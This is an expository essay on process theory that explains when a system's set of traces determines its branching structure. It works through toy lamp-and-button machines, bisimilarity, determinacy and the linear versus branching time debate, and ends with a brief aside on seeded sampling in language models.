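# When a set of traces and a branching structure carry the same information

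## What do a set of traces and a branching structure each record?

Computer scientists have two standard ways to describe everything a system might do. One is to collect a step-by-step record of what goes in and what comes out during each possible run. The other is to draw a tree that starts at the root and branches for every step the system could take next, so that each point shows what the system could still do from there. Process theory, the field that compares such descriptions, deals mostly with computer programs that run at the same time and exchange messages, but its definitions apply to anything that moves in separate steps.

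The claim that a running machine can still halt has two readings. In a branching structure, it means that at least one branch from the machine's current state leads to a halt. In a set of traces, which are the runs the machine could produce, it means that some trace begins exactly as the current run has and ends in a halt. The two readings agree for many machines. For others they differ, and then someone who has only the set of traces cannot tell whether the machine can still halt from its current state.

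### The reliable machine

We can define the terms using a small machine with a lamp and two buttons, "go" and "stop". The machine is always in one of two states, running or halted. A state is everything about the machine that affects what it can do next. At each step, the lamp shows "on" if the machine is running and "off" if it has halted, and then someone presses a button. The press is the step's input and the lamp is its output. While the machine is running, "go" keeps it running and "stop" halts it permanently. Once it has halted, the buttons can still be pressed but have no effect. We call this the reliable machine.

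*A Short Introduction to Process Theory* (Middelburg, 2016) gives such a description four parts: a set of states, a set of labels for steps, a set of transitions (each one a state, a label and a next state), and an initial state. The reliable machine starts in the running state and has four transitions. From running, the label on/go leads back to running and on/stop leads to halted. From halted, off/go and off/stop both lead back to halted.

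A trace is the record of one run, step by step. It keeps the labels and drops the states. With two steps there are four possible sequences of presses, and each of them comes with exactly one sequence of lamps:

| Presses | Lamp at each step | Trace | State afterwards (not in the trace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| go, go | on, on | on/go, on/go | running |
| go, stop | on, on | on/go, on/stop | halted |
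| stop, go | on, off | on/stop, off/go | halted |
| stop, stop | on, off | on/stop, off/stop | halted |

In each step the lamp comes before the press, so the machine's response to a press shows up only in the next step. This order matters for a flaky machine, which may or may not respond to a "stop", though it seems a minor detail here.

The trace set contains every trace the machine can produce, of every length. There are 2ⁿ traces with n steps. Middelburg counts all finite traces, including the empty one, while Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, use infinite traces and repeat the last state of a finished run forever. The choice makes no difference for the reliable machine, because an infinite trace belongs to it exactly when all its finite beginnings do. Claims that use "always" or "eventually" need infinite traces.

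The branching structure is the tree of states and next steps. At the root, the machine is running and there are two branches. The "go" branch leads to a point where the machine is still running and the choice of button still matters. The "stop" branch leads to a point where the machine has halted, and it stays halted along both branches from there. Two steps down, the tree has four points, with the machine running at one and halted at the other three.

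For this machine, we can easily get the tree from the list by merging the four traces wherever their beginnings agree. So both engineers are right, and each could work out anything the other knows.

### Conditions on a run, on all the runs, on the tree

A trace property is a condition that each trace meets or fails on its own, such as "at every step after a stop, the lamp is off." Clarkson and Schneider identify a trace property with the set P of traces that meet it. A system with trace set T has the property when T ⊆ P, that is, when every trace it can produce lies in P. One of their examples is the security rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file.

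The reliable machine satisfies the condition "any two traces with the same presses show the same lamps". Showing that a machine violates this condition takes two traces. The condition is a hyperproperty, which means that it applies to the whole trace set and may compare traces. Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set H of trace sets, and a system has it when its trace set T ∈ H. They also give the example of a service contract that requires a mean response time, over all runs, of at most one second. A slow run is acceptable if slow runs are rare, so nobody can judge it without looking at the others.

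A branching-time property is a condition on the branching structure. An example is "from every reachable state the machine can reach a halt". The reliable machine has this property because it has always either halted already or can be halted with one press of "stop".

The same machine does not satisfy the similar claim that every run eventually halts, because somebody might press "go" forever. So the possibility of a halt differs from the certainty of one, and no trace property can express the possibility. Suppose we disconnect the "stop" button, so that endless "go" is the only run left. Every trace property that held before still holds, since T ⊆ P cannot become false when T shrinks, but the machine can no longer halt.

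A hyperproperty comes closer to what the second engineer meant. One such condition on the trace set is "for every trace and every point along it, some trace in the set agrees with it up to that point and later shows the lamp off." Disconnecting the button makes this condition false, as it should. However, the condition covers every moment, while she was speaking only about the present one.

### When two trees count as the same

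A drawing of a tree includes incidental details, such as how many states the designer used. The important information is which steps are possible at each moment, so process theorists check whether two systems can match each other's steps, state by state, indefinitely. If they can, the systems are bisimilar, and their trees count as the same.

Middelburg defines this as a relation between the states of the two systems. The two initial states must be related. Whenever two states are related and either can take a step, the other must be able to take a step with the same label, and the two resulting states must also be related.

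A second machine has three states, called running, just halted and long halted. While it is running, "go" keeps it running and "stop" takes it to just halted. From there any press takes it to long halted, where it stays. The lamp is on in the running state and off in the other two. This machine is bisimilar to the reliable one. To show this, we relate running to running, and the reliable machine's one halted state to both just halted and long halted. From the running pair, on/go leads back to the same pair, and on/stop leads to halted and just halted, which are related. From halted and just halted, either press leads to halted and long halted, which are also related, and any further press leads back to that pair. Each machine can therefore match every step of the other, so the extra halted state doesn't change the behaviour.

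Matching can also fail when the traces agree. In Middelburg's split connection, a network part, data comes in at one port and leaves by one of two others, left or right. In the intended version, the arrival of the data leads to a state from which both exits are open. In a second version, it leads to one of two states, each with a single exit. Both versions produce the same traces, in which data comes in, leaves on the left or the right, and so on. But when the second version takes in data and reaches the state with only the left exit, the only state in the intended version that could match it is the one with both exits open. These two states don't match, because data can leave on the right from only one of them. Middelburg rejects the second version as a description of the device because the choice of exit comes too early.

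### Who settles the next step?

The faulty split connection makes an internal choice, which is a choice the system makes without any trace label recording it at the time. The arrival has the same label whichever exit the device has chosen, so the trace doesn't show the choice until the departure.

A system is deterministic if each state has at most one next state for each visible step label. The reliable machine is deterministic because "go" and "stop", which lead to different states, are different labels. The faulty split connection is not deterministic because the same arrival label can lead to two states.

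"At most one" allows for none. Middelburg's bounded counter, which counts up and down between 0 and a limit, is deterministic but can still refuse, because it has no step for counting up when it is at the limit. The reliable machine is input-enabled, meaning it can never refuse an input. Traces distinguish refusing an input from ignoring it. If a running machine ignores a "stop", some trace contains that press with the lamp still on at the next step, whereas if it refuses the "stop", no trace contains the press at that point.

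A system is input-indexed if it has exactly one run for each sequence of inputs, with every input recorded in the trace. The table above shows that the reliable machine meets this condition for two steps, and it does so for any number of steps. Recording the inputs matters because, without the presses, the first two rows of the table would be identical (on, on), although one run leaves the machine running and the other leaves it halted.

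A machine can be deterministic and input-enabled without being input-indexed. Suppose the reliable machine had a second lamp that flashed red or green at random in every step, and the label included the colour. The machine would still have at most one next state per label and accept every press, but one sequence of presses would have many runs. The flash is not an internal choice, because the label records it at once. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a type of state machine, due to Goguen and Meseguer, that rules out such random outputs by construction. One function gives the next state for each state and command, and another gives the output for each state. The first function returns exactly one value for every state and command, so the machine is deterministic and accepts every command.

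### The dispute of the 1980s

Computer scientists have treated the two descriptions as rivals. Around 1980, they had just begun to prove programs correct using temporal logic, a notation for claims with words like "always" and "eventually". Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, noticed that his colleagues were reading the same formulas in two ways. On the branching-time view, all possible futures are equally real, and "eventually P" means that P happens in every one of them. On the linear-time view, only one future will occur, and "eventually P" means that P happens in that one.

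The paper's title refers to a consequence of this. "Not never halted" denies that the machine will never halt. In linear time this is the same as "eventually halted", because a single run either reaches a halt or doesn't. The two differ in branching time. When the reliable machine is running, "not never halted" is true because some branch leads to a halt, but "eventually halted" is false because the branch of endless "go" doesn't.

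Lamport proved that each of his two logics, linear-time and branching-time, can express an assertion that the other cannot. The argument of the disconnected button shows that the branching-time assertion "not never P" has no linear-time equivalent, because removing executions from a model can make it false, while every linear-time assertion that was valid stays valid. His branching-time logic, in turn, has no equivalent of the linear-time assertion "P will at some point become true and stay true".

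He then recommended branching time for nondeterministic programs and linear time for concurrent ones, because the alternatives mean different things in each. Some nondeterministic algorithms pursue all possibilities at once and succeed if any of them does, so the property to state is that some branch succeeds. When two programs run concurrently, the alternatives are possible orders of events. Only one order will occur, but a proof has to cover every order that could.

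Lamport also remarked that the two views coincide for a deterministic system. The term is easy to misread today, because he meant that each state has at most one next state of any kind. The reliable machine is not deterministic in this sense as long as both buttons work, because there is a choice between them.

Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, accepted Lamport's results but rejected the conclusion he drew from them. They pointed out that the results concern the two particular logics he had defined, and that a richer branching-time logic, such as their CTL*, covers both. They conceded that linear time is generally adequate for verifying existing concurrent programs, because people usually want properties that hold on all runs and so can reason about an arbitrary run.

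But we sometimes need to assert that alternative runs exist. Emerson and Halpern gave the example of a process that waits for characters from a keyboard. A correct design must allow it to wait forever, in case nobody types, and also to receive a character and go to work. The natural linear-time formula requires that on every run the process either waits forever or eventually goes to work. A program that goes to work on every run satisfies that formula, even though it cannot wait forever. "Whenever someone presses stop, the machine halts" has the same weakness, since a machine without a stop button satisfies it. Emerson and Halpern seem plainly right on this point, and it applies to the claim that a machine can still be stopped, which also asserts that an alternative run exists.

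### Information, logic and observation

A good part of the dispute was about the logics rather than what trees and trace sets contain. Lamport interpreted both of his logics over the same model, a set of states together with a set of sequences of states, and only the reading of the formulas differed. What a logic can express is a separate question from what information a description contains. Lamport thought a logic should express less than the model contains, because it should hide irrelevant details, and he called the idea that more expressive is always better "misguided". So even if some linear-time logic has no formula for "a halt is possible", the trace set may still contain that information. For the reliable machine, all of the information is in the shared beginnings of the traces.

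An observer standing next to a machine has only the run so far, and perhaps some notes on earlier ones, rather than the machine's tree or trace set. Clarkson and Schneider observe that a person watching a black box can see which alternatives the system permits, because it sometimes takes them, but cannot see which ones it denies. For example, seeing the lamp go out once after a "stop" proves that such runs exist, but the observer can't conclude that "stop" never works, even after a thousand runs in which it did nothing.

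Bisimilarity is harder still to check. Middelburg describes bisimilar systems as ones that no conceivable experiment can tell apart, if the experimenter detects only which actions happen at each stage. This is true only if "conceivable" is read broadly. Van Glabbeek, in *Branching Time and Abstraction*, reports the main criticism of branching-time comparisons: they draw distinctions that nobody can observe without extraordinary abilities, such as copying a system in the middle of a run, together with what he calls global testing, which means making sure that every possible response has been seen. In the split connection, an observer who watches the data leave on the left doesn't learn whether the right exit was open a moment before. To find out, she would have to copy the device just after the data arrived and let all the copies run. The data could leave by either exit in copies of the intended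 version, but would leave by the same exit in every copy of the faulty one.

Researchers have also studied many weaker observers. *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum I*, a survey of such comparisons, motivates several of them by "button pushing experiments" on machines, and finds fifteen different notions of sameness for the systems it covers. Whether two machines count as the same therefore depends heavily on the observer's equipment. Van Glabbeek takes this as the reason to keep the tree. A branching-time comparison does not depend on anyone's equipment, and a protocol verified in those terms remains valid for the weaker observers too. In the engineers' puzzle, whether the collection of runs fixes the tree likewise depends only on the two descriptions, not on whether anyone could test it.

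## Why do traces fix the branching of a deterministic system?

An engineer who knows that a system is deterministic, meaning that each state has at most one next state for each visible step label, can work out its tree from its complete trace set. Two deterministic systems with the same trace set are bisimilar, so only one deterministic tree fits the traces. *Determinism → (event structure isomorphism = step sequence equivalence)* (Vaandrager, 1991) already described this result as well known, and the proof needs little beyond the definitions.

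### The proof

For any state s, let T(s) be the set of finite label sequences that the system can produce from s. For the initial state, this is the trace set. Take two deterministic systems with the same trace set, and relate a state p of the first to a state q of the second whenever T(p) = T(q). We must show that this relation meets the conditions for bisimilarity.

It holds between the two initial states, because we assumed that the trace sets are equal.

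Next, suppose that T(p) = T(q) and that p can take a step labelled a to a state p′. Then the one-step sequence a is in T(p), and so in T(q), which means q can also take a step labelled a. Since the second system is deterministic, that step leads to exactly one state, which we call q′.

It remains to check that T(p′) = T(q′). Take the sequences in T(p) that begin with a, and delete the first a from each. This leaves exactly T(p′), because every run from p that begins with a continues from p′. Doing the same to T(q) leaves exactly T(q′). Since T(p) = T(q), the results are equal. The argument also works with p and q exchanged, so the systems can match each other's steps forever.

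The deletion step also works for longer sequences. If a sequence u takes a deterministic system from r to r′, then T(r′) consists of the traces in T(r) that begin with u, with u removed. *A Short Decidability Proof for DPDA Language Equivalence via First-Order Grammars* (2010) uses this form in comparing deterministic machines that have a stack for memory. If two states agree on all traces of up to n steps, then after both take the same k steps, they still agree on traces of up to n − k steps. So the traces of up to ten steps are enough to draw the tree to a depth of ten.

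The proof fails if p has two steps labelled a that lead to different states. Deleting the a then leaves a single set of the sequences that can follow from either state, with no way to tell which sequence belongs to which state. The result can also fail if only one of the two systems is deterministic. The intended version of Middelburg's split connection is deterministic and the faulty version is not, and they have the same traces but are not bisimilar.

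Conversely, bisimilar systems always have the same traces, even if they are not deterministic, because each can match any run of the other step by step.

For deterministic systems, finite traces also settle the infinite ones. Suppose every finite beginning of an endless sequence is a trace. In a deterministic system each beginning leads to one state, and the next beginning extends the same path by one step, so together they make up an endless run. Without determinism, each beginning might come from a different path, and no single path might go on forever. (This assumes that every endless path counts as a run, which fairness conditions can change.)

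### Rebuilding the tree

We can also construct the tree directly. Each finite trace becomes a node, and the empty trace is the root. A trace h has one child for each label a such that h followed by a is also a trace, and the branch to that child is labelled a. The tree is deterministic because no node has two outgoing branches with the same label, and its traces are the ones we started with. By the theorem, every deterministic system with these traces is bisimilar to this tree.

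The first few histories of the reliable machine look like this. The last column is for the version with a redundant third state, which distinguishes "just halted" from "long halted".

| History | Labels that can follow | State in the two-state machine | State in the three-state machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | on/go, on/stop | running | running |
| on/go | on/go, on/stop | running | running |
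| on/stop | off/go, off/stop | halted | just halted |
| on/stop, off/go | off/go, off/stop | halted | long halted |

The construction uses only the first two columns, so it produces the same tree for both machines. The tree is infinite but contains only two different futures, one for histories without a "stop" and one for histories with a "stop". Merging histories that have the same future gives a machine with two states, whichever machine produced the traces. The traces therefore fix the tree and the smallest number of states that can generate it, but not the number of states in the actual machine.

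Middelburg gives a less artificial example, the merge connection, which takes in data at either of two ports and sends it out at a third. One version has a separate state for each combination of datum and entry port, and another has a state only for each datum. With two possible data, the first version can reach five states and the second three. Both are deterministic and have the same traces. The entry port appears in the trace when the data arrives, but storing the port afterwards doesn't change what the device can do.

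Systems with different internal mechanisms can also produce the same traces. *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains* (Bolander, Gierasimczuk and Occhipinti Liberman, 2021) describes two rooms, one with a switch and the other with a lamp, and a person who can see only the room she is in. She can learn that if she flips the switch and walks next door, she will find the lamp on, but she can never learn whether the switch alone turned it on or the circuit also contains a movement detector that responds to her arrival. Both circuits give her the same observations after every sequence of actions, so everything she could do and see next is the same with either one.

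The traces of a deterministic system also determine what it refuses to do. If Middelburg's bounded counter has a limit of 3, no trace that begins with three steps up continues with a fourth, so the counter must refuse it. Failure equivalence compares systems by the labels they may refuse after each trace. Vaandrager lists it among the equivalences that coincide with trace equivalence and bisimilarity for deterministic systems.

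We can also use the construction to answer the question about halting. In a deterministic machine, the run so far leads to exactly one state. So if some trace begins with that run and ends in a halt, a branch from that state leads to a halt, and the two readings of "the machine can still halt" agree.

However, the construction doesn't detect when the system isn't deterministic. It turns the traces of the faulty split connection into the tree of the intended version, with both exits open after the data arrives. The engineer therefore has to check the design to learn whether a system is deterministic, because the trace set doesn't show it.

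### Systems as functions

The result takes a simpler form for an input-indexed machine, which has exactly one run for each sequence of inputs. Its trace set is the graph of a function that maps each input sequence i₁, i₂, … to the output sequence o₁, o₂, … it produces. The nth output can depend only on the first n inputs, because the later ones have not arrived yet, so oₙ = f(i₁, …, iₙ).

In the reliable machine, the lamp comes before the press in each step, so the nth lamp depends only on the first n − 1 presses. It is off if any of them was "stop" and on otherwise. This rule describes the entire trace set. It also gives the tree, because each history has one branch for "go" and one for "stop", and the rule determines the next lamp on each branch.

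A Mealy machine is a standard device for computing such functions. It works like the state machine of Goguen and Meseguer, except that each output may depend on the current input as well as the state. *The SL synchronous language, revisited* (Amadio, 2018) defines one with an initial state q₀ and two functions, which we call next and out. The first output is o₁ = out(i₁, q₀) and the state after it is q₁ = next(i₁, q₀). The second input acts on q₁ in the same way, and so on.

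A deterministic system that rejects some inputs is not input-indexed, but it is easy to convert into one that is. Bolander and colleagues replace an action that is sometimes unavailable with an attempt at it. For example, "open the door" is impossible when the door is locked, so it becomes "try to open the door", which is always possible and leaves a locked door closed. Each action then leads from every state to exactly one next state.

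The theorem covers more than input-output functions. The machine whose second lamp flashes at random is deterministic, so its traces fix its tree, even though no function from presses to lamps describes it.

A matching result holds for a family of programming languages. *Reactive concurrent programming revisited* (Amadio, Boudol and colleagues, 2018) studies programs made of threads, pieces of code that run side by side and communicate by signals. Time is divided into instants. A signal starts each instant absent, and once a thread emits it, it stays present until the instant ends. The label of a step lists the signals present at the beginning and at the end of the instant. A program is reactive if, for every choice of input signals, it can finish the instant and is reactive again afterwards. A thread that waits for a signal and then immediately waits for it again isn't reactive, because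 once the signal is present, the thread loops and the instant never ends.

Amadio and colleagues state that trace equivalence and bisimilarity coincide for programs that are both reactive and deterministic. They need reactivity because they use infinite traces. If a program could get stuck in its third instant, the run leading there would have no infinite continuation and would be missing from the trace set. In a reactive program, every finite run can continue forever, so every finite trace is the beginning of an infinite one. They remark that the result "reduces considerably the debate" about when two programs should count as equivalent.

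### Internal choices that make no difference

Engelfriet (1985), in *Determinacy → (observation equivalence = trace equivalence)*, extended the theorem from deterministic systems to determinate ones, which may make internal choices. A system is determinate if all the states it can reach through the same sequence of visible steps are equivalent.

Equivalence here has to allow for silent steps, which produce no label. Two states are weakly bisimilar if each can match the other's steps. A state can match a visible step with the same visible step and any number of silent steps before and after it, and can match a silent step by doing nothing. In the lecture notes *Operational methods in semantics*, Amadio (2025) defines determinate systems in these terms and proves that two determinate systems with the same traces are weakly bisimilar.

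The proof is almost the same as the one above. We again relate states with equal sets of traces. A silent step in a determinate system leads to an equivalent state with the same traces, so the other system can stay where it is. For a visible step labelled a, there may now be several next states instead of one, but they are all equivalent and so have the same traces. Taking the traces that start with a and deleting that first a therefore gives the set of traces of any one of these states.

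For example, suppose that after a "stop" the reliable machine must cut the power and lock the brake before the next step can begin. It can do these in either order, and no label records which came first. After the press, the machine passes through one of two intermediate states, depending on which job it does first. Both lead silently to the state in which both jobs are finished, and from then on the lamp is off whatever anyone presses. All the states after the press are weakly bisimilar, so the machine is determinate. It has the same traces as the original reliable machine and is weakly bisimilar to it, although it makes an internal choice every time someone stops it.

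Similarly, the scheduler may run the threads in any order during an instant without changing the result, because emitting a signal can never block another thread and no thread can detect that a signal is absent before the instant ends. Amadio derives determinism from strong confluence, which means roughly that when two different small steps are possible, the program can take them in either order and reach the same state, apart from the names of internal signals. But this depends on the signals carrying no data. Amadio and colleagues give the example of two threads that emit "true" and "false" on the same signal. If the later value replaces the earlier one, the order of the threads determines which value the program shows. Esterel, a related language, avoids this problem by combining the values with a function that gives the same result in any order.

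Joining determinate systems can also produce one that is not determinate. In an example from Amadio's lecture notes, one component offers a choice between a and b, and its partner can only take part in a. Each is determinate on its own. When they are connected so that a happens privately between them, the combined system can still do b, or it can silently do a and lose the chance to do b, and no label records which happened. Amadio therefore uses a stronger condition, confluence, under which taking one available step never removes another. Joining components preserves confluence when they share no visible actions and interact only over private connections. Kahn networks, in which programs pass data through queues and never wait on several queues at once, meet this condition, so their parts can run in parallel at any speed and the results stay predictable.

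Amadio points out that a program may appear determinate because the scheduler on a particular computer always runs the program's parts in the same order. The same program may behave differently on another computer, so identical results from repeated tests may be evidence about the scheduler as much as about the program.

A further limitation is that weak bisimilarity ignores silent steps even when they go on forever, so it treats a process that does nothing as equivalent to one in an endless silent loop. Both have only the empty trace, so the theorem still holds, but a user who cares whether a machine has finished or is still busy needs a finer comparison. Amadio discusses one that adds a visible clock tick, which can occur only when no silent step is possible. The idle process can tick and the looping one can't, so their traces differ.

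### One run per input sequence, or one run in all

"Deterministic" can mean that a system has one run for each sequence of inputs, or that it has only one run in total. Definitions do not always make clear which is meant. One of several definitions that Amadio lists from automata theory requires each reachable configuration to have at most one successor. If a configuration includes the inputs still to come, this gives one run per input sequence. There is only one run in total if a configuration contains just the machine's state and the condition allows at most one successor of any kind.

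The reliable machine has one run for each input sequence, so its tree still branches at every press. A halt can therefore be possible without being certain. Lamport's two views coincide only for systems with one run in total.

A closed system, which receives no inputs from outside, has only one run if it always starts in the same state and each state has at most one next state. Apart from the beginnings of that run, the system has a single trace, and its tree is a line. "Some run reaches a halt" and "every run reaches a halt" are then claims about the same run, so anything possible in such a system is also necessary.

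A closed system can seem to have more options than it has to someone who doesn't know its state. Bolander and colleagues describe a system with a single action and one visible property, q, which repeats the pattern true, true, false. Someone who knows only that q is true now might think it could be true or false next. But the full history allows only one continuation, so someone who has watched from the start can always tell which value comes next.

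We can turn the reliable machine into a closed system by having a timer press the buttons. If the timer presses "go" twice and "stop" from then on, the only run is on/go, on/go, on/stop, off/stop, and so on with the lamp off, so a halt is both possible and certain from the first step. If the timer always presses "go", the only run is on/go repeated forever, and a halt is impossible even though the "stop" button works. With this timer, a machine whose "stop" button is disconnected has the same run, so the two closed systems have the same trace set and, by the theorem, bisimilar trees. Replacing the timer with one that presses "stop" would halt the first machine but not the second, but this difference appears in neither the traces nor the trees of the closed systems.

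## What does a hidden choice inside a system conceal from its traces?

The traces of a deterministic system determine its tree, and so do the traces of a system whose internal choices don't affect its later behavior. But many systems make internal choices that do affect it. Two faulty versions of the reliable machine show what the traces of such systems leave out.

The flaky machine works like the reliable one, except that a "stop" given while it is running may either halt it or leave it running. The running state therefore has two steps labelled on/stop, one to the halted state and one back to running. You can't tell from the label which step the machine took, but you can tell from the lamp at the next step.

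The flaky-or-deaf machine makes one further choice when someone switches it on. It silently becomes either flaky or deaf and never changes again. In flaky mode, it behaves like the flaky machine. In deaf mode, it accepts every press but ignores every "stop", so the lamp stays on forever.

Neither machine is determinate, because the same labels can lead to both running and halted, which are not equivalent.

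### Same traces, different trees

In every trace of the flaky machine, the lamp is on at the first step. It can go off only at the step right after a "stop", and then it stays off. Every sequence of labels that follows these rules is a trace, because the machine may have responded only to the stop just before the lamp went off.

If someone presses "stop" k times before the last step, the same presses can produce k + 1 traces, one for each "stop" that might take effect and one in which none does. Summed over all possible presses in n steps, this gives (n + 1)2ⁿ⁻¹ traces. The flaky machine therefore has six two-step traces, compared with four for the reliable machine.

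The flaky-or-deaf machine produces all of these traces in its flaky mode. In its deaf mode, it produces the traces in which the lamp is always on, whatever is pressed. The flaky machine can produce those too, by ignoring every "stop". If F is the set of traces from the flaky mode and D is the set from the deaf mode, then D ⊆ F, so F ∪ D = F and the two machines have the same trace set.

Their trees differ. The flaky machine is always either running or halted, and a single heeded "stop" takes it from running to halted. It therefore has the branching-time property that a halt can be reached from every reachable state. The flaky-or-deaf machine lacks this property because it can reach the deaf state, from which no branch leads to a halt.

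The machines aren't bisimilar either. The lamp is off in the flaky machine's halted state, so only its running state could match the deaf state. But on/stop can lead from running to halted, while from deaf it always leads back to deaf, where the lamp is on.

A hyperproperty that worked for the reliable machine also fails here. It requires every partial run to match the start of some trace that ends in a halt, and the flaky-or-deaf machine satisfies it even though the machine may be unable to halt. Any partial run of the deaf mode matches the start of such a trace, but only the flaky mode can complete that trace.

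An assumption about endless runs could separate the two trace sets. Suppose the manufacturer guarantees that the flaky mode can't ignore "stop" forever if someone keeps pressing it. Then only the flaky-or-deaf machine has the endless trace in which "stop" is pressed again and again and the lamp stays on. The finite traces remain the same, so nobody could tell the machines apart from a finite record.

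### A harder pair than the textbook one

Process theorists usually illustrate such differences with two small processes, a.(b + c) and a.b + a.c, where the dot means "then" and the plus sign means "or". After doing a, the first process can still do either b or c. The second has two steps labelled a, one leading to a state where only b is possible and the other to a state where only c is. Both processes have the traces a, ab and ac, and the empty trace. *Theory of processes* (2010) explains the difference this way, and *Equivalence-Checking on Infinite-State Systems* uses a similar pair to show why concurrency theorists usually consider trace equivalence too coarse. Middelburg's split connection has the same structure, with the arrival of the data as a and the two exits as b and c.

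In the textbook pair, each branch of a.b + a.c offers something that the other lacks. The deaf mode offers nothing that the flaky mode lacks, so a closer analogy is a.(b + c) compared with a.(b + c) + a.b. The lecture slides *Concurrency Theory* (Mennicke, 2025) give a simple case of this kind. One coffee machine takes a coin and can then serve coffee. Another may do the same, or it may take the coin and then do nothing. The machines have the same traces, but their completed traces differ. These are the traces of runs that end where no further step is possible, and only the second machine has one that consists of the coin alone. Completed traces don't help with the deaf machine, which never gets stuck because it accepts every press.

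We can also compare what the systems can refuse to do. After a, the process a.b + a.c may refuse c, whereas a.(b + c) never does. Failure equivalence therefore distinguishes the textbook pair, but it doesn't distinguish our two machines. After a "stop", a deaf machine refuses to show the lamp off, and so does a flaky machine that has just ignored the "stop". The flaky machine can match the deaf one indefinitely by ignoring every "stop", and the same labels are available to both at every step.

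That imitation is enough for most of the comparisons in the literature. Van Glabbeek's *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum I* arranges twelve of them by how finely they distinguish processes. We can apply them without considering silent steps if we let the machine settle its mode at the first press instead of just before it. Under nine of the twelve, the flaky machine and the flaky-or-deaf machine are then equivalent. The exceptions are bisimilarity, a related comparison called 2-nested simulation, and possible-futures semantics. Possible-futures semantics records the set of traces that could still follow from each state a history may lead to. For a deaf machine, this is the set of traces in which the lamp is always on, and no state of the flaky machine has that set.

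### What an observer cannot rule out

From the shared trace set, we can still tell whether a machine might ever halt and show the lamp off. *Coalgebraic Tools for Bisimilarity and Decorated Trace Semantics* (Caltais, 2013) reports that trace equivalence is the weakest congruence that preserves claims of the form "this process may ever perform action a". A congruence is an equivalence that still holds for a whole system when we replace one of its parts with an equivalent part, and the weakest one ignores as many differences as it can while preserving these claims. Traces therefore keep just enough detail to tell us whether a machine might ever show the lamp off, whatever larger system contains it. Both of our machines might do so at the moment we switch them on, since each could still go on to halt.

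To work out what the traces describe later in a run, an engineer who knows the machine's design can watch the labels and, after each step, list every state the machine could be in. When several possible steps have the same label, her list includes all the states they lead to. Computer scientists call this the subset construction, because it turns a nondeterministic machine into a deterministic one whose states are sets of the original states.

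| What she has seen | Possible states of the flaky machine | Possible states of the flaky-or-deaf machine | Labels that can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp always on; no press yet, or the last press was "go" | running | running, deaf | on/go, on/stop |
| Lamp always on; the last press was "stop" | running, halted | running, halted, deaf | on/go, on/stop, off/go, off/stop |
| Lamp has gone off | halted | halted | off/go, off/stop |

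Suppose she has just pressed "stop" on the flaky-or-deaf machine and has all three states on her list. If the lamp is off at the next step, she crosses out running and deaf. If it is on, she crosses out halted, but she still can't tell whether the machine ignored this "stop" or ignores all of them. Fifty more presses wouldn't tell her either if the lamp stayed on.

With n states, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible non-empty lists, so the subset construction can produce a very large machine. The flaky-or-deaf machine has seven possible lists, but only three occur.

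The subset construction gives the same tree for both machines. The lists differ, but the same labels connect them in the same way. The trees had to match because the construction preserves the traces and its result is deterministic, and by the theorem only one deterministic tree fits a given trace set. We would also get this tree by rebuilding it from the traces alone.

In this tree, a halt remains reachable from every point. That is correct if "the machine can still halt" means that an observer can't rule out a halt on the evidence so far. For a deaf machine, it is wrong if the phrase means that the machine can halt from its actual state. Traces show what is possible given the observer's evidence, so the original tree is needed to determine what is possible from the actual state.

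If the machine's actual state can lead to a halt, then some trace continues the run so far and ends in a halt. The converse can fail, so the trace set includes every continuation the machine can still produce but may also include some it no longer can. An engineer who finds no halting continuation in the trace set can conclude that the machine will not halt, whatever choices it has made.

### Recording the choice as an input

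We can make the traces distinguish the machines by treating each hidden choice as an extra input. Each "stop" then comes with a coin that reads "heed" or "ignore". The first step also includes a mode, "flaky" or "deaf". To give both machines the same kinds of input, the plain flaky machine also receives the mode, but the mode doesn't affect its behavior.

Each machine is now input-indexed. Let pᵢ be the press at step i and cᵢ the coin that comes with it. The lamp at step n follows these rules:

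- In the flaky machine, it is off exactly when, for some i < n, pᵢ is "stop" and cᵢ is "heed".
- In the flaky-or-deaf machine, it is off exactly when the mode is "flaky" and the same condition holds.

The trace sets now differ after a single press. When the mode is "deaf", "stop" is pressed and the coin reads "heed", the lamp at the next step is off in the flaky machine and on in the flaky-or-deaf machine. Because both machines are deterministic under the new labels, their traces also determine their trees.

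This method of turning a hidden choice into an input works for any nondeterministic transducer. *Retracing some paths in Process Algebra* (Abramsky, 2014) describes how Robin Milner, a founder of process theory, started from transducers in 1975. Like a Mealy machine, a transducer has a function Q × X → Y × Q that takes a state and an input and returns an output and the next state. Milner's version also allows a transducer to have no response to some inputs. In a nondeterministic transducer, the function returns a set of such pairs, any of which may occur. To turn the hidden choice into an input, we number the pairs in each set and add an input c that selects a pair by its number. The function then takes a state and two inputs, x and c, and returns a single pair.

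The numbering is arbitrary, so it can create new differences. Suppose that heads means "heed" in one flaky machine and "ignore" in another. The machines have the same tree when the coin is left out, but including it gives them different traces, even though the difference doesn't matter to anyone pressing the buttons. Milner considered a similar case in which the weather settles a process's internal choices and an experimenter can control the weather. By repeating an experiment in every kind of weather, she could see every possible response. But she would also learn which weather goes with which response, and bisimilarity leaves that out.

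The modeller must also decide when the hidden input arrives. The machine could get a fresh coin toss at each step, or it could get the whole endless list of tosses at startup, as a random seed. If every toss on the list reads "ignore", no halt is reachable after startup, even in the flaky machine. With a fresh toss at each step, a halt remains reachable as long as the machine is running. The two versions have the same finite traces once we hide the tosses again. So recording a hidden choice doesn't by itself show when the system makes it, and that timing affects claims about what is still possible.

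Language models are a practical example. They write text in small pieces called tokens. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler draws one at random. A user who sees every token sees the result of each draw immediately, so the draw is more like the random red or green flash than the ignored "stop". One prompt can still lead to many texts. If the user also fixes the seed of the random number generator, the prompt, settings and seed should together determine the text.

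On a shared server, the same seed may not reproduce the same text. The server can process several users' requests together, and the size of the group can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because the hardware rounds after each addition, a different order can change the last digits of a result. When two tokens are nearly tied, that change can alter which one is drawn, and the texts may diverge from there. Other users' requests are then another hidden input, which the seed doesn't record.

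### Who controls the added input?

The person at the buttons supplies the presses but not the coins or the mode. After the repair, a trace lists all of these together, so a reader could easily mistake a possible halt for one the person can bring about. For example, the flaky-or-deaf machine halts after being switched on if the mode is "flaky", she presses "stop" and the coin reads "heed", but she controls only the press.

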